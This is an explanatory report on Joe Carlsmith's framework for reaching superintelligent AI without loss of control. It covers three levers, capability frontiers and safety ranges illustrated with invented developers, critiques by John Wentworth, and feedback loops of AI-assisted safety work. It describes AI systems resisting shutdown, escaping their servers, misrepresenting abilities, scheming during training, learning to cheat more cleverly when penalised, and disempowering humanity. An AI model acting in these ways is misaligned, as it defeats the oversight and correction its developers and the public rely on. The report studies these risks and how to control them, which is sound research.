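# Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint: Joe Carlsmith's framework for AI strategy

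## The framework and the problem it addresses

Joe Carlsmith identifies three things a civilization can improve in order to reach superintelligent AI without losing control of it: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. He set out this framework in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith 2025), published on 11 March as the third essay in the series "How do we solve the alignment problem?". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given AI development carries, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith calls the three "security factors"; this report calls them "levers". The framework rests on a definition of success and a distinction between facts that nobody chooses and the responses people choose.

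### The author and the series

Carlsmith is a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate. Forethought's profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists his earlier post as senior advisor at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, where he worked on existential risk from AI. Before he wrote much about how to address the danger, he wrote two long reports on the danger itself. The first, in 2021, was about AI systems that seek power, and the second, in 2023, was about "scheming", in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training to gain power later. The present series replaces a rougher four-part one, *How might we solve the alignment problem?*, which has been marked as almost entirely superseded since December 2025.

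The first three essays came out within a month, in February and March 2025. The first defines the alignment problem, the second covers when AI systems would have reason to seek power, and the third sets out the framework. Most of the later essays are about one part of that framework, safety progress. They cover how to use AI labour for safety research, how to shape AI systems' motivations, and how to limit what the systems can do. Capability restraint didn't get its own essay until the tenth, dated 19 March 2026, which was still the latest in the series on Carlsmith's list of posts at the end of July 2026.

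Carlsmith changed employers after publishing the framework and before publishing the essay on restraint. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he would start in mid-November at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he states that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself. Readers may want to keep both facts in mind, since the kind of restraint he discusses would also bind Anthropic.

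### Superintelligence and loss of control

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay, defines superintelligent AI as AI that is vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task where such a margin is possible (it isn't in tic-tac-toe). An AI that only just meets this definition still counts. Companies and countries don't, although they outperform individuals at many tasks. Carlsmith borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. If Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best individual player.

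An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power, for example by resisting shutdown, escaping from the computers it runs on, misrepresenting its abilities or acquiring resources without permission, and neither its user nor its designer intended it to do so. Carlsmith expects the incentive for this to be widespread, because power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different motives could share it. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue behaviour happens on such a scale, and humans and better-behaved AI systems fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AI systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.

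Carlsmith prefers this term to "AI takeover" because "takeover" suggests a plot. Many AI systems with conflicting aims could go rogue separately, keep competing with one another, and still end up together holding all the power. He compares this to humans, who became the dominant species even though no person or group rules the world. This possibility weakens the argument that rival AI systems would keep each other in check.

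The second condition, about intention, excludes many bad outcomes. If people willingly hand power to AI systems, without manipulation or coercion, and the systems never go rogue, the result does not count as loss of control, however bad it is. An AI general that invades a neighbour on a dictator's orders is not going rogue, though it would be if it then refused to give the army back. The framework is therefore about one kind of AI catastrophe, and it covers mass unemployment, AI-assisted tyranny and deliberate misuse only where they affect the choice of remedy.

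In his introduction to the series, Carlsmith uses "the alignment problem" to mean the problem of getting safe access to the benefits of superintelligence. Developers' incentives to build more capable systems, and to do so before someone else does, make this problem harder. So does the number of developers, since any one of them might proceed unsafely.

### Two ways of not failing

Carlsmith counts any loss of control as failure and distinguishes two grades of success. "Victory" means avoiding loss of control and gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, for instance in medicine and science. "Costly non-failure" means avoiding loss of control but giving up some of those benefits. He aims for victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

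Victory requires access to the benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning that some humans could realise them if they chose. A world would qualify even if nobody asked the AI to cure cancer, or if a totalitarian regime had the access and used it for bad ends. Victory also does not have to last. Carlsmith grants that one actor might gain safe access to superintelligence when it is already too late to stop somebody else's rogue system. He deliberately does not require permanent safety, or even safety for the next few decades, partly to keep the subject manageable and partly because he distrusts attempts to settle the whole future in advance.

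Costly non-failure may not last. Today's world has so far avoided loss of control without the benefits of superintelligence, but the threat remains. Carlsmith uses the term "transition benefits" for the help a well-directed superintelligence could give in making the next generation of AI safe, coordinating rivals and deciding wisely what to do next. He cares about these benefits most, and anyone who gives them up has to show that safety can last without them.

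In addition to the two grades, Carlsmith distinguishes outcomes by what a civilization builds and whether it can safely use it. A civilization *avoids* the alignment problem if it builds no superintelligent AI agents. An agent is roughly a system that makes and carries out its own plans. A civilization *handles* the problem if it builds such agents and keeps control but cannot safely use their main abilities. It might, for example, trust them only with mathematics. It *solves* the problem if it builds them, keeps control and can safely use those abilities. Solving the problem is a victory by definition. Avoiding or handling it can also lead to victory if the benefits come from elsewhere, such as narrower AI systems or humans with enhanced minds.

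### Problem profile and competence profile

Whether a civilization fails depends on how hard the problem is and how well the civilization responds. Carlsmith calls the first factor the "problem profile", meaning the underlying technical facts that bear on alignment. People are uncertain about these facts and cannot change them. His examples include which training methods produce scheming by default and how much competitiveness a developer would lose by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable to humans.

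A third question, on which there is now some evidence, is what kinds of error in a training signal lead to what kinds of misbehaviour. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If that pattern persists in stronger systems, it would be an unwelcome feature of the profile.

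These facts have the form "if developers use this training method, then this outcome follows." Developers choose which method to use, but what that method leads to is outside their control.

The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which a civilization would achieve victory or costly non-failure. For example, two civilizations might both find, unluckily, that the cheapest way to train a strong AI agent produces a schemer. In one, developers have tests that catch the scheming, and a regulator can make them stop and use a more expensive method. In the other, nobody has such tests and the fastest developer continues. Only the first civilization's competence profile includes this problem profile. Carlsmith describes competence as much more "up to us" than the problem profile, though he adds that any particular "we" has only limited control over it.

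Carlsmith often compresses both profiles into single scales, from easy to hard and from less to more competent. On a harder profile, problems arise more consistently, in more kinds of AI system, and take more effort to fix. He acknowledges that this compression loses detail. A strategy such as heavy investment in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) may work well on one profile and poorly on another, and a single scale of difficulty doesn't show that.

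### The sum

In words, Carlsmith's rule is to take each possible problem profile, multiply the chance of facing it by the chance of avoiding failure on it, and add up the results:

P(avoiding failure) = Σ P(profile) × P(avoiding failure, given that profile)

This sum is slightly more general than defining a competence profile as a range. A range either includes a problem profile or it doesn't, but the sum can also represent a civilization that would get through a given problem profile six times out of ten.

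Carlsmith attaches no numbers to the rule. The following ones are purely illustrative, with the whole variety of possible profiles squeezed into three.

| Problem profile | Chance of facing it | Chance of avoiding failure on it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 18.0% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 67.5% |

The remaining 32.5% is the probability of failure. More than half of that, 18 points, comes from the hard profile, which has only a one-in-five chance of being the real one. The easy profile, the most likely of the three, contributes 2.5 points.

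The total does not distinguish victory from costly non-failure. Suppose that the 67.5% consisted entirely of victories, and that a drastic ban on AI would raise the chance of avoiding failure to 90%, all of it costly non-failure. The ban would be better only if costly non-failure were worth more than three quarters as much as victory (0.75 × 90 = 67.5). Choosing between the two therefore requires knowing how much each outcome is worth as well as how likely it is, which is presumably why Carlsmith states his aim in terms of expected value.

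### Improving the odds at the margin

Carlsmith's aim is to increase civilizational competence "on the margin in the highest-expected-value ways". He distinguishes this from trying to ensure safety whatever the problem profile turns out to be. Ensuring safety even if every technical fact turned out as badly as possible may be very hard, and trying to do so would take effort away from other work.

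Carlsmith gives two examples of over-insurance. In the first, people who concentrate on making AI "provably safe", with something like a mathematical guarantee, may neglect duller but practical ways to improve safety. In the second, which is deliberately extreme, an algorithmic breakthrough suddenly lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that can easily take over the world. A planner determined to survive even this may end up favouring a highly coercive, centralized world government, which has many drawbacks in all the other scenarios.

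The arithmetic supports Carlsmith's point. If a scenario has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, complete protection against it raises the overall success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the protective measure also lowers the success rate on the easy profile from 95% to 94.7%, that takes 0.15 points off the overall rate, so the measure does more harm than good. This calculation leaves out the harm that a coercive world government would do to people's freedom, because that harm is not a loss of control to AI.

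A strategy still has to cover the hard case as well as the easy one. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he complains that many approaches to alignment have no answer for that case beyond "our plan is to die." A year later he made the same complaint about opponents of capability restraint. If they admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing AI down, he argued, then their plan for those scenarios is to die.

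The warning and the complaint are compatible only if one can tell a hard profile worth insuring against from a far-fetched one. That depends on probabilities, about which informed people disagree widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum essay, compares person-years of effort and concludes that alignment is harder than the steam engine and probably easier than the Apollo program. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025), starts from a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that shows three distributions over levels of difficulty, which is close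 to what the first factor in Carlsmith's sum requires.

Such disagreement has a large effect. If the chances of the easy, medium and hard profiles change to 5, 15 and 80% while the success rates in the table stay the same, the total drops from 67.5% to just under 22%, even though the civilization is just as competent.

Some pessimistic forecasts reflect expectations about how people will respond, not only the problem profile. Bensinger and colleagues hold that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe, so their pessimism depends on what people do. The forum essay considers the problem less difficult but still does not expect the work to be finished in time. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whose lectures Christiano and Wiblin present, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes a better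 response would lower the risk, but he expects it to stay exceptionally high even under realistic policies. Considering the two factors separately helps distinguish the claim that the problem is harder than people think from the claim that the response is worse than they think, which calls for different evidence.

It is unclear how much more the framework contributes. The sum is an elementary rule of probability that holds whatever the facts are, so it can't be used to choose between courses of action until somebody supplies the numbers. Carlsmith calls the series a high-level vision of how to get to a solution, not a solution itself, and says that many of his conclusions are not new. AI strategists had argued about technical safety research, dangerous-capability tests and pauses for years before he grouped them under three headings. The grouping clarifies priorities if people use it to discover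 that they have put their effort in the wrong place, but if they only defend the same plans in new terms, Carlsmith has renamed known ideas.

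## The capability frontier, the safety range and the three levers

Carlsmith bases the three levers on what he calls a highly simplified toy model of AI safety. The model has a single scale of AI capability, with two lines on it for each developer. The levers are ways of moving the lines or finding out where they are.

### Two lines on one scale

The scale measures how powerful an AI system is. Carlsmith counts both the system's abilities and the "affordances" people give it, meaning opportunities to act, such as internet access or control of a company's servers. A model that can run code unattended therefore ranks higher than the same model in a chat window.

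A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range is the most powerful AI it is able to build or deploy safely. Despite its name, the safety range works as an upper limit, and the rule is to keep the frontier within it. Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and uses no symbols, but with F for the frontier and S for the safety range, a developer obeys the rule as long as

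S − F ≥ 0

and the difference S − F is its safety margin.

Carlsmith grants that deployment isn't simply safe or unsafe, but thinks the model works with any fixed standard of safety, such as a maximum probability of failure. A stricter standard shrinks the safety range. A developer that tolerates a 1% chance of losing control might have a safety range that extends to a capability level of 70, while one with the same technology that tolerates only 0.1% might have a range that extends to 50. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether a developer has exceeded its safety range, because they accept different levels of risk.

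The model contains no estimate of where any real developer stands. Someone who thinks the problem profile is easy would draw the safety range very high, and someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might not draw it at all. Carlsmith also takes no position on how the safety range has moved over time. He builds the model around loss of control but notes that it also applies to milder rogue behaviour and to other dangers that grow with AI capability.

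Staying within the safety range is not enough for victory in Carlsmith's sense, because a developer could fully control a system and still fail to get useful work out of it. A more detailed model would separate safety from "elicitation", the ability to draw out what a system can do, but Carlsmith skips that distinction for simplicity.

### What each lever does to the lines

Safety progress raises the safety range and makes a given level of capability easier to develop safely. The second effect matters because a developer may decide not to make its system safe if doing so means falling behind its rivals. Carlsmith has three kinds of work in mind. Developers can learn to control an AI's motivations. They and others can restrict its options for going rogue, both by limiting what it can do in the environment where it runs and by making the wider world harder to attack. They can also give it stronger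 incentives to cooperate.

Risk evaluation aims to establish where the two lines are and to forecast where a given piece of development or deployment would put them, but it moves neither line itself. Carlsmith's examples include tests for dangerous capabilities and motivations, and a better scientific understanding of AI in general. Risk evaluation also includes forecasts based on expert judgement or on scaling laws (which relate the resources spent on training to the resulting performance), cost-benefit analyses, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use).

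Capability restraint keeps the frontier from passing the safety range. A developer may hold back out of caution, or others may limit the computing power, money or talent available to it. Several developers may agree to hold back and credibly verify that everyone complies, or a government may enforce a rule. Carlsmith also counts social pressure, such as protests, boycotts and withdrawals of investment. Restraint also includes abandoning one type of system for a safer one.

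All three levers are abilities. A developer that could halt a training run has capability restraint even if it has no reason to halt one.

Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition through a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. The slime represents loss of control. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a currently weak flashlight that shows where the slime is, and capability restraint is the ability to wait until the slime is gone or to walk around it.

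To reach superintelligence safely, a developer has to make enough safety progress to bring superintelligence within its safety range. Until then, it has to avoid unsafe development, which takes restraint and reasonably accurate risk evaluation. Carlsmith compares this to climbing Everest, which is simple to describe but hard to do. A civilization that chose to avoid the alignment problem would need only restraint.

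### Two developers

Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch, with these invented numbers. Alder has a frontier of 60 and a safety range of 70, so its safety margin is 10 points. That margin would fall to −10 if Alder took its planned step to 80. Birch has a frontier of 55 and a safety range of 50, so its margin is already −5. Birch is now in the more dangerous position even though its AI is weaker, and anyone who watched only the most capable developer would miss this.

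| Lever | What Alder needs | What Birch needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | A safety range 10 points higher before it takes the step | A safety range 5 points higher at once |
| Risk evaluation | Evidence that 80 lies beyond its safety range | Evidence that its present system already does |
| Capability restraint | The ability to stop at 70 or below | The ability to stop, and to withdraw or limit the present system |

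Partial success with one lever changes how much is needed from the others. If new training methods raise Alder's safety range by 8 points, to 78, a step to 80 is still unsafe, but a step to 75 is safe. Alder then needs only enough restraint to scale back its plan rather than cancel it.

Alder has to estimate all of these numbers. If its tests put the safety range at 85 when it is really 70, Alder will take the step believing it is safe and end up 10 points beyond its limit. If they put it at 62, Alder will stop 8 points short of what it could have built safely and lose the benefits. The forecast of the frontier can be wrong too, since a training run that Alder expected to end at 68 may end at 74. Risk evaluation therefore has to estimate the capability frontier, the safety range and the effect of the next step accurately.

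Birch's case exposes a gap in the definitions. If the frontier is the most powerful AI a developer has built or deployed *so far*, it can never fall, and Birch would still have a frontier of 55 after switching off its system. The model makes better sense if the frontier is the most powerful system a developer still operates or could restart at will. Birch can then return to safety by retiring the system or removing some of its affordances, without waiting for a technical advance.

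Even if Alder discovers that 80 is too far and cancels the step, Birch's system is still beyond Birch's safety range, and a loss of control would harm Alder's staff as much as anyone else. Alder may also find it hard to stick to its decision. Carlsmith points out that each developer may fear that the other will gain power or market share, which gives both a reason to take bigger risks. Alder leads by only 5 points, so it can slow down without falling behind only until Birch has gained those 5 points. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith adds that a developer that drops out of the race leaves the others as dangerous as before, although it can still help them by giving away safety research.

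For the world as a whole, the relevant figure is the smallest safety margin among all developers:

minimum of (S − F) over all developers ≥ 0

Alder and Birch have an average margin of +2.5, but the lower of their two margins is −5. More developers make the condition harder to meet. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of staying within its safety range, the chance that all of them do is about 90% for two developers and about 60% for ten.

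The minimum is a simplification, because one developer's mistake doesn't always lead to loss of control. Alder's safe and stronger AI might help to catch Birch's rogue one. Assuming independence is also unrealistic, because developers read the same research, use similar tests and may be subject to the same laws.

### What developers share, and backdrop capacity

Carlsmith calls such shared influences "collective factors", and each lever has its own. Published research on controlling AI systems affects many developers' safety ranges, as does how well the world has prepared for rogue AI. Shared tools for testing and forecasting improve everyone's risk evaluation. Norms, agreements and enforcement affect how far each developer can or will advance AI capabilities.

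Carlsmith then defines a civilization's safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint as all the factors, individual and collective, that ultimately determine those three abilities in each developer. Each developer thus has its own capability frontier and safety range, and the civilization as a whole has neither. A civilization improves a lever by improving what its developers can do.

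Sharing safety research is one way to do that. An unpublished breakthrough at Alder raises Alder's safety range and leaves Birch's at 50. If Alder publishes its methods and they also work at Birch, Birch's range might rise to 57, which would make its present system safe. But Carlsmith notes in the essay on restraint that sharing safety research can sometimes leak valuable trade secrets. If Birch also learned how to build a system at 62 and built it, publication would leave Birch with the same negative margin as before, but with a more capable system.

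Carlsmith adds a catch-all to the three levers called "backdrop capacity", which is roughly how strong, flourishing and functional a civilization is in general. It covers wealth, technological progress, health, education, happiness, and the quality of public discussion and scientific understanding. It also includes trustworthy institutions, access to good advice, the ability to settle conflicts, and virtues such as prudence and integrity. A country with competent courts and a well-informed public will probably regulate AI better, even if it didn't develop them with AI in mind. Advanced AI could greatly improve backdrop capacity or degrade it.

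In *AI for AI safety*, the fourth essay of the series, Carlsmith describes the influence of backdrop capacity on loss of control as "more diffuse" and doubts that people concerned with safety should actively focus on it. One reader agrees, in a comment on the essay, that civilizational wisdom is diffuse but proposes the narrower target of using AI advisers to make particular actors wiser. The essay includes something like this under capability restraint, where AI advice helps individual actors make better decisions. The same improvement in judgement therefore counts as backdrop capacity when a whole population gains it and as capability restraint when Alder's board does.

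Backdrop capacity is a catch-all for anything that affects the danger without fitting under one of the three levers, so no example could show the list to be incomplete. This limits what one can claim for the levers. One can still dispute Carlsmith's judgement that effort aimed at the levers does more good than effort aimed at civilization in general. That judgement is plausible when time is short, but less obvious over several decades, in which better schools and institutions could change who makes decisions about AI.

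### Hard cases

The definitions classify an activity by its effect on the lines, regardless of what the people doing it call themselves. This matters for interpretability research, which bears on both risk evaluation and safety progress. Carlsmith puts a better scientific understanding of AI under risk evaluation, but adds in a note that it "overlaps notably" with safety progress, because making systems safe is closely connected to understanding when they are safe. In the fourth essay, he mentions labelling neurons, an interpretability task, while discussing safety progress.

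Looking inside a model can count as risk evaluation or safety progress, depending on how the findings are used. Suppose Alder's researchers find signs that a model is deceiving them. If they report this, Alder learns that its safety range is lower than it thought, but neither the safety range nor the capability frontier has moved. If they use the finding to successfully train the deception out, the safety range rises.

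The two uses can interfere with each other. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes an approach called "Bumpers", which relies on trial and error with perhaps half a dozen safeguards and largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. The post acknowledges that developers who repeatedly rely on the same tests create selection pressure that undermines those tests. After many rounds of correction, a model may pass because it is safe, or because the developers have in effect selected for whatever passes. Raising the safety range this way can therefore make it harder to tell where the range is.

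Interpretability research might also move the capability frontier. Another reader of *AI for AI safety* doubts that researchers could easily use knowledge of how AI minds work to design safer systems without also making more capable ones. If that is right, interpretability research can affect the capability frontier, the safety range and our knowledge of where both lie.

A safety case sets out evidence about whether a planned system lies within the safety range, so Carlsmith lists it under risk evaluation. But a law that forbids the next step until someone has accepted the safety case is capability restraint. In his essay on restraint, Carlsmith favours such a law at the national level, with safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight and a neutral third party to certify them. Developers could write excellent safety cases without such a law, or satisfy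 a strict one with worthless documents.

Export controls on advanced chips count as capability restraint because they limit a developer's computing power and so hold back its frontier. But they hold back only foreign developers. If Alder's government stops chip sales to Birch, Birch may get stuck at 55, which is still beyond its safety range, while Alder remains free to go on to 80. Carlsmith's definition refers to holding back development when safety requires it, and a control that a government adopts for commercial or military advantage may have nothing to do with anyone's safety range. It might still help by giving Alder a longer lead in which to be careful, though Alder might not use the lead that way.

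Carlsmith counts hardening, which means making the world more resistant to attack by rogue AI, as safety progress. This is his least intuitive classification, because hardening doesn't change the AI itself. He includes it because a developer can safely deploy a more powerful system in a world where that system could do less harm. The fourth essay's examples include better cybersecurity, monitoring for rogue activity, tools that detect manipulation, and faster vaccine development. Hardening also helps careless developers as much as careful ones. If it raised every safety range by 6 points, Birch's would rise from 50 to 56, making its present system safe, while Alder's would reach 76, still short of the planned 80.

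Hardening can also weaken restraint. Carlsmith notes that under some proposals, countries would restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them with cyberattacks. Better cybersecurity would make those threats less credible, so a measure that raises the safety range everywhere could also remove one way of holding a frontier back.

Carlsmith lists restricting what an AI can do as safety progress, alongside hardening. A further difficulty is that such restrictions can also look like restraint, because the capability scale includes affordances. If Birch cuts its system off from the internet, one could say either that Birch can now run a powerful system safely, which raises the safety range, or that its system has become less powerful, which lowers the frontier. The safety margin grows either way, so the verdict on Birch doesn't change.

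### Wentworth's objections

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more general criticism in the comments on *AI for AI safety*, where Carlsmith replied to him. Wentworth holds that a good division of a subject should reflect some pattern in the subject itself, and he doubts that the two lines and the three levers all pass this test. (He also charges the fourth essay with mapping the debate about AI safety instead of the AI systems, which is a separate complaint.)

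Carlsmith starts with a single scale of capability, which he calls an obvious oversimplification but a reasonable one for a toy model, as long as people remember that it is a toy. Real systems are uneven. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes the frontier systems of early 2025 as ranging from middle-school to graduate-level knowledge, depending on the subject and on how far a task lies from their training data. If one system is better at biology and another at hacking, neither is simply "the most powerful".

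Carlsmith notes in a footnote that capability has many dimensions, and says the model extends naturally to them because the aim is then to avoid unsafe regions of capability. This works for the rule, but less well for the picture of a step from 60 to 80, since Alder might expand safely in one direction and dangerously in another, and would have to know which. Other plans make a similar simplification. *The Checklist*, a staged plan for AI safety work, openly assumes that risk and capability rise together in a fairly predictable way.

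By 2026 Carlsmith himself was warning that treating capability as one-dimensional can mislead people who design restraint. Narrow or less agentic systems might provide many of the same benefits with less danger, and a single scale hides that option. The objection is a minor problem for the toy model as an introduction, but a more serious one for any policy that takes the scale literally.

Wentworth also criticises the phrase "able to deploy safely", which he thinks could mean at least three things. It could mean what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right according to the best current understanding, which he says no company of more than about ten people has ever done in a new field. It could mean what the company could deploy safely given how well its staff can realistically coordinate. Or it could mean what the company can aim for in practice without ending in disaster.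 Alder's safety range might be 70 on the first reading, 63 on the second, and 58 on the third, which accounts for the mistakes it will actually make. If its frontier is 60, Alder is safe on the first two readings but not the third.

This is the most damaging of Wentworth's objections. Carlsmith replies that he had already listed it among the complexities he left out. His list mentions that a developer that *can* build something safely may still choose an unsafe way of doing it, and that the standard for "able" needs specifying. Listing the problem doesn't solve it, because the answer to the model's main question, whether a developer is within its safety range, depends on how "able" is read. The reading also affects which lever applies. On the ideal reading, a sloppy company has a high safety range and fails for lack of caution, which belongs to capability restraint. On the realistic readings,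 the sloppiness itself lowers the safety range, so fixing it is safety progress.

He also asks whose lines and whose evaluation Carlsmith means. Developers have different frontiers and safety ranges, and survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith answers by quoting the third essay's passage on several developers. Carlsmith is right on this point, since the essay defines the levers for each developer before defining them for a civilization.

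Carlsmith gives a different answer about evaluation. Wentworth wants to know who does the analysis, who reads it, how it reaches the people who decide, and why they would act on it. Carlsmith agrees that the framework doesn't specify any of this, but thinks doing so would be too much detail. That is defensible for a general framework, but these details often decide the outcome. If Alder's safety team correctly puts the range at 70 but the managers who approve the step to 80 never see the result, Alder has good risk evaluation by most people's standards and still takes the unsafe step.

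The last objection, from Wentworth, is that there is no reason to treat the frontier and the safety range as the two basic quantities. The average of the two and the difference between them would describe a developer just as fully, since either pair can be calculated from the other. For Alder the average is 65 and the difference is 10, and for Birch they are 52.5 and −5. Wentworth says the choice could be justified if the frontier and the safety range were mostly independent, or if most interventions affected only one of them, but he thinks neither is true.

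Carlsmith concedes that the lines are not independent, but he still finds it natural to think of risk as rising with the frontier, and of the ability to make AI safe as having to keep up. He doesn't see how Wentworth's alternatives would improve matters.

The hard cases support Wentworth on the facts, since interpretability may raise both lines and a limit on an AI's affordances can count as moving either. But this matters little, because describing the same information differently can't change the verdict on any developer. The two lines also have a practical advantage over the average and the difference. If Alder raises its safety range by 10 points, only one line moves, whereas the average rises by 5 and the difference by 10. The difference alone would be a poor guide, because a civilization that stops at 20 with a safety range of 30 has the same margin as one at 90 with a safety range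 of 100, but gets far fewer of the benefits of AI.

Wentworth accepts one of Carlsmith's divisions, the one between risk evaluation and the other two levers, because it follows the standard distinction between finding out what is true and acting on it. In a broad class of problems, he says, people can settle the factual questions without regard to what they will do about them, so this division needs less defence than the others, though it isn't always the right one. Wentworth may be conceding too much, since Carlsmith himself admits an overlap here. Developers who use their tests to correct a model change what they can learn from those tests, so they can't always settle the facts first and act afterwards.

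Carlsmith's general defence is that every framework trades subtlety for simplicity. He tried versions that included more of the complexities and decided against them. Besides the omissions already discussed, his long list includes the difference between developing a system and deploying it, the varying severity of rogue behaviour, and how risks from different developers might interact. He regards the choice between frameworks as partly a matter of taste, and hopes that his use of this one in the rest of the series will justify it.

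In the fourth essay, Carlsmith uses these concepts to describe two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI helps to build still more capable AI, which pushes the capability frontier up. In the second, safe AI labour strengthens the three levers. He says the second loop must either raise the safety range fast enough to keep up with the frontier or hold the frontier back. He also identifies a "sweet spot" on the capability scale, where AI can greatly improve the levers but cannot yet disempower humanity.

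In the same essay, Carlsmith worries that the abilities needed to automate AI development will arrive well before those needed for safety work. A single scale can't represent this, because it gives each system one overall level of capability. He also allows that each lever might have its own sweet spot, with AI becoming useful for coordination, say, before it becomes useful for alignment research.

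Carlsmith uses the capability frontier and the safety range mainly in the third and fourth essays. He summarises the fifth to ninth without mentioning either, and the tenth begins from the three levers again. The series therefore supports his defence of the levers better than his defence of the frontier and the safety range.

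## Safety progress and the use of AI labour to speed it up

Carlsmith uses the term "alignment research" for work on shaping what AI systems want, limiting what they can do, giving them reasons to cooperate, and finding safer ways to get the same abilities, for example through systems that are not agents. The term excludes hardening the outside world, which he also counts as safety progress.

Making a model more useful is a different aim from safety progress, although the same work often serves both. Suppose Alder, the invented developer with a capability frontier of 60 and a safety range of 70, trains its model to write better code. Its frontier rises, but its safety range does not change. If Alder instead trains the model to stop claiming that a failed test has passed, customers get a better product, and Alder can also trust a stronger version with more. Carlsmith takes some comfort from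 this overlap, because companies will pay to solve problems that keep them from selling a product. They have less reason to pay to solve problems that customers never see, such as whether a model would still behave well if it could escape supervision.

### Two feedback loops

In the capability loop, AI helps to build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use safe AI to improve the three levers, which gives them safe access to more capable AI. They can then use that AI to improve the levers further. Carlsmith calls running the safety loop on purpose "AI for AI safety". He means any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to deal with the alignment problem, without requiring humans to make radical progress on alignment first.

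The effect of AI labour on the safety margin depends on how much it speeds up capability research and safety research. Suppose that with human researchers alone, Alder's frontier and safety range both rise by 5 points a year, so its safety margin stays at 10. AI labour then doubles the pace of capability research to 10 points a year.

| Effect of AI labour on safety research | Yearly rise in the safety range | What happens to Alder's margin |
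|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | Gone in two years |
| Half as fast again | 7.5 points | Gone in four years |
| Twice as fast | 10 points | Stays at 10 |

In the middle case, Alder runs out of margin even though safety research is going faster than ever. It could keep the margin by limiting the growth of its frontier to 7.5 points a year.

A sceptic can object that the safety loop isn't comparable to the capability loop, because safety research only allows developers to use the better AI researchers that capability research produces. If Alder freezes its frontier at 60, its AI goes on doing safety research but gets no better at it, and Carlsmith concedes in a note that the "feedback" part then stalls. Feedback on safety may also be slower to get. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that a failure which appears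 only during days of unsupervised work takes many long runs to observe, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

The objection is right about the mechanism but does less damage to the strategy. Even if the safety feedback loop stops accelerating, safety work still makes steady progress, which is enough while frontier capabilities aren't advancing. The strategy is in trouble if nobody can restrain capabilities, because safety must then outpace them even though their feedback loop is stronger.

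### The sweet spot and the stage beyond it

AI is in the sweet spot when it is capable enough to improve the levers radically but would have no real chance of success if it tried to disempower humanity. Its chance of success depends partly on human countermeasures, so people can extend the sweet spot to more capable AI by strengthening those countermeasures, and AI can help them do it.

Suppose Alder cannot yet rely on its AI's motivations, so its safety range of 70 is the level at which AI would gain a real chance of disempowering humanity. If AI becomes useful enough for safety work at 62, the sweet spot is 8 points wide, and a frontier rising 10 points a year crosses it in under ten months. Hardening that raised the upper limit to 76 would extend the crossing to about seventeen months.

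Carlsmith doesn't assume that a sweet spot exists. AI might become able to disempower humanity before it becomes able to help much, or frontier AI might pass through the sweet spot too fast for its help to matter. People might also have plenty of time but still fail to get useful work out of the systems.

Carlsmith calls the range above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. The danger grows as the systems gain more and easier ways to do so, and as fewer of them would need to cooperate. Carlsmith doubts that limiting a superintelligent agent's options will ever be enough by itself. A civilization that intends to build such agents will therefore have to enter the spicy zone eventually, and by then must be good at shaping AI systems' motivations.

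The sweet spot also gives a reason to pause at one time rather than another. Suppose governments can sustain a pause of exactly one year. If they use it at level 55, human researchers gain a year with rather weak AI assistance. At 65, they gain a year in which AI could transform the work. At 75, they would spend the year relying on AI that could already take over. A pause of fixed length is therefore most useful at 65.

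Carlsmith then questions whether the budget is fixed. An early pause gives governments practice at coordination, gets monitoring under way and makes further restraint politically thinkable, so six months at 55 might make two years at 65 possible. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who promises to race to the brink and stop at the last second. He finds no conclusive argument for saving restraint until the sweet spot. The answer probably depends on what limits restraint in practice. If the limit is a developer's lead over a rival, which can be used only once, that favours waiting, but treaties, inspectors and political habits tend to grow with use, which favours starting early.

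### Is an automated alignment researcher the easier target?

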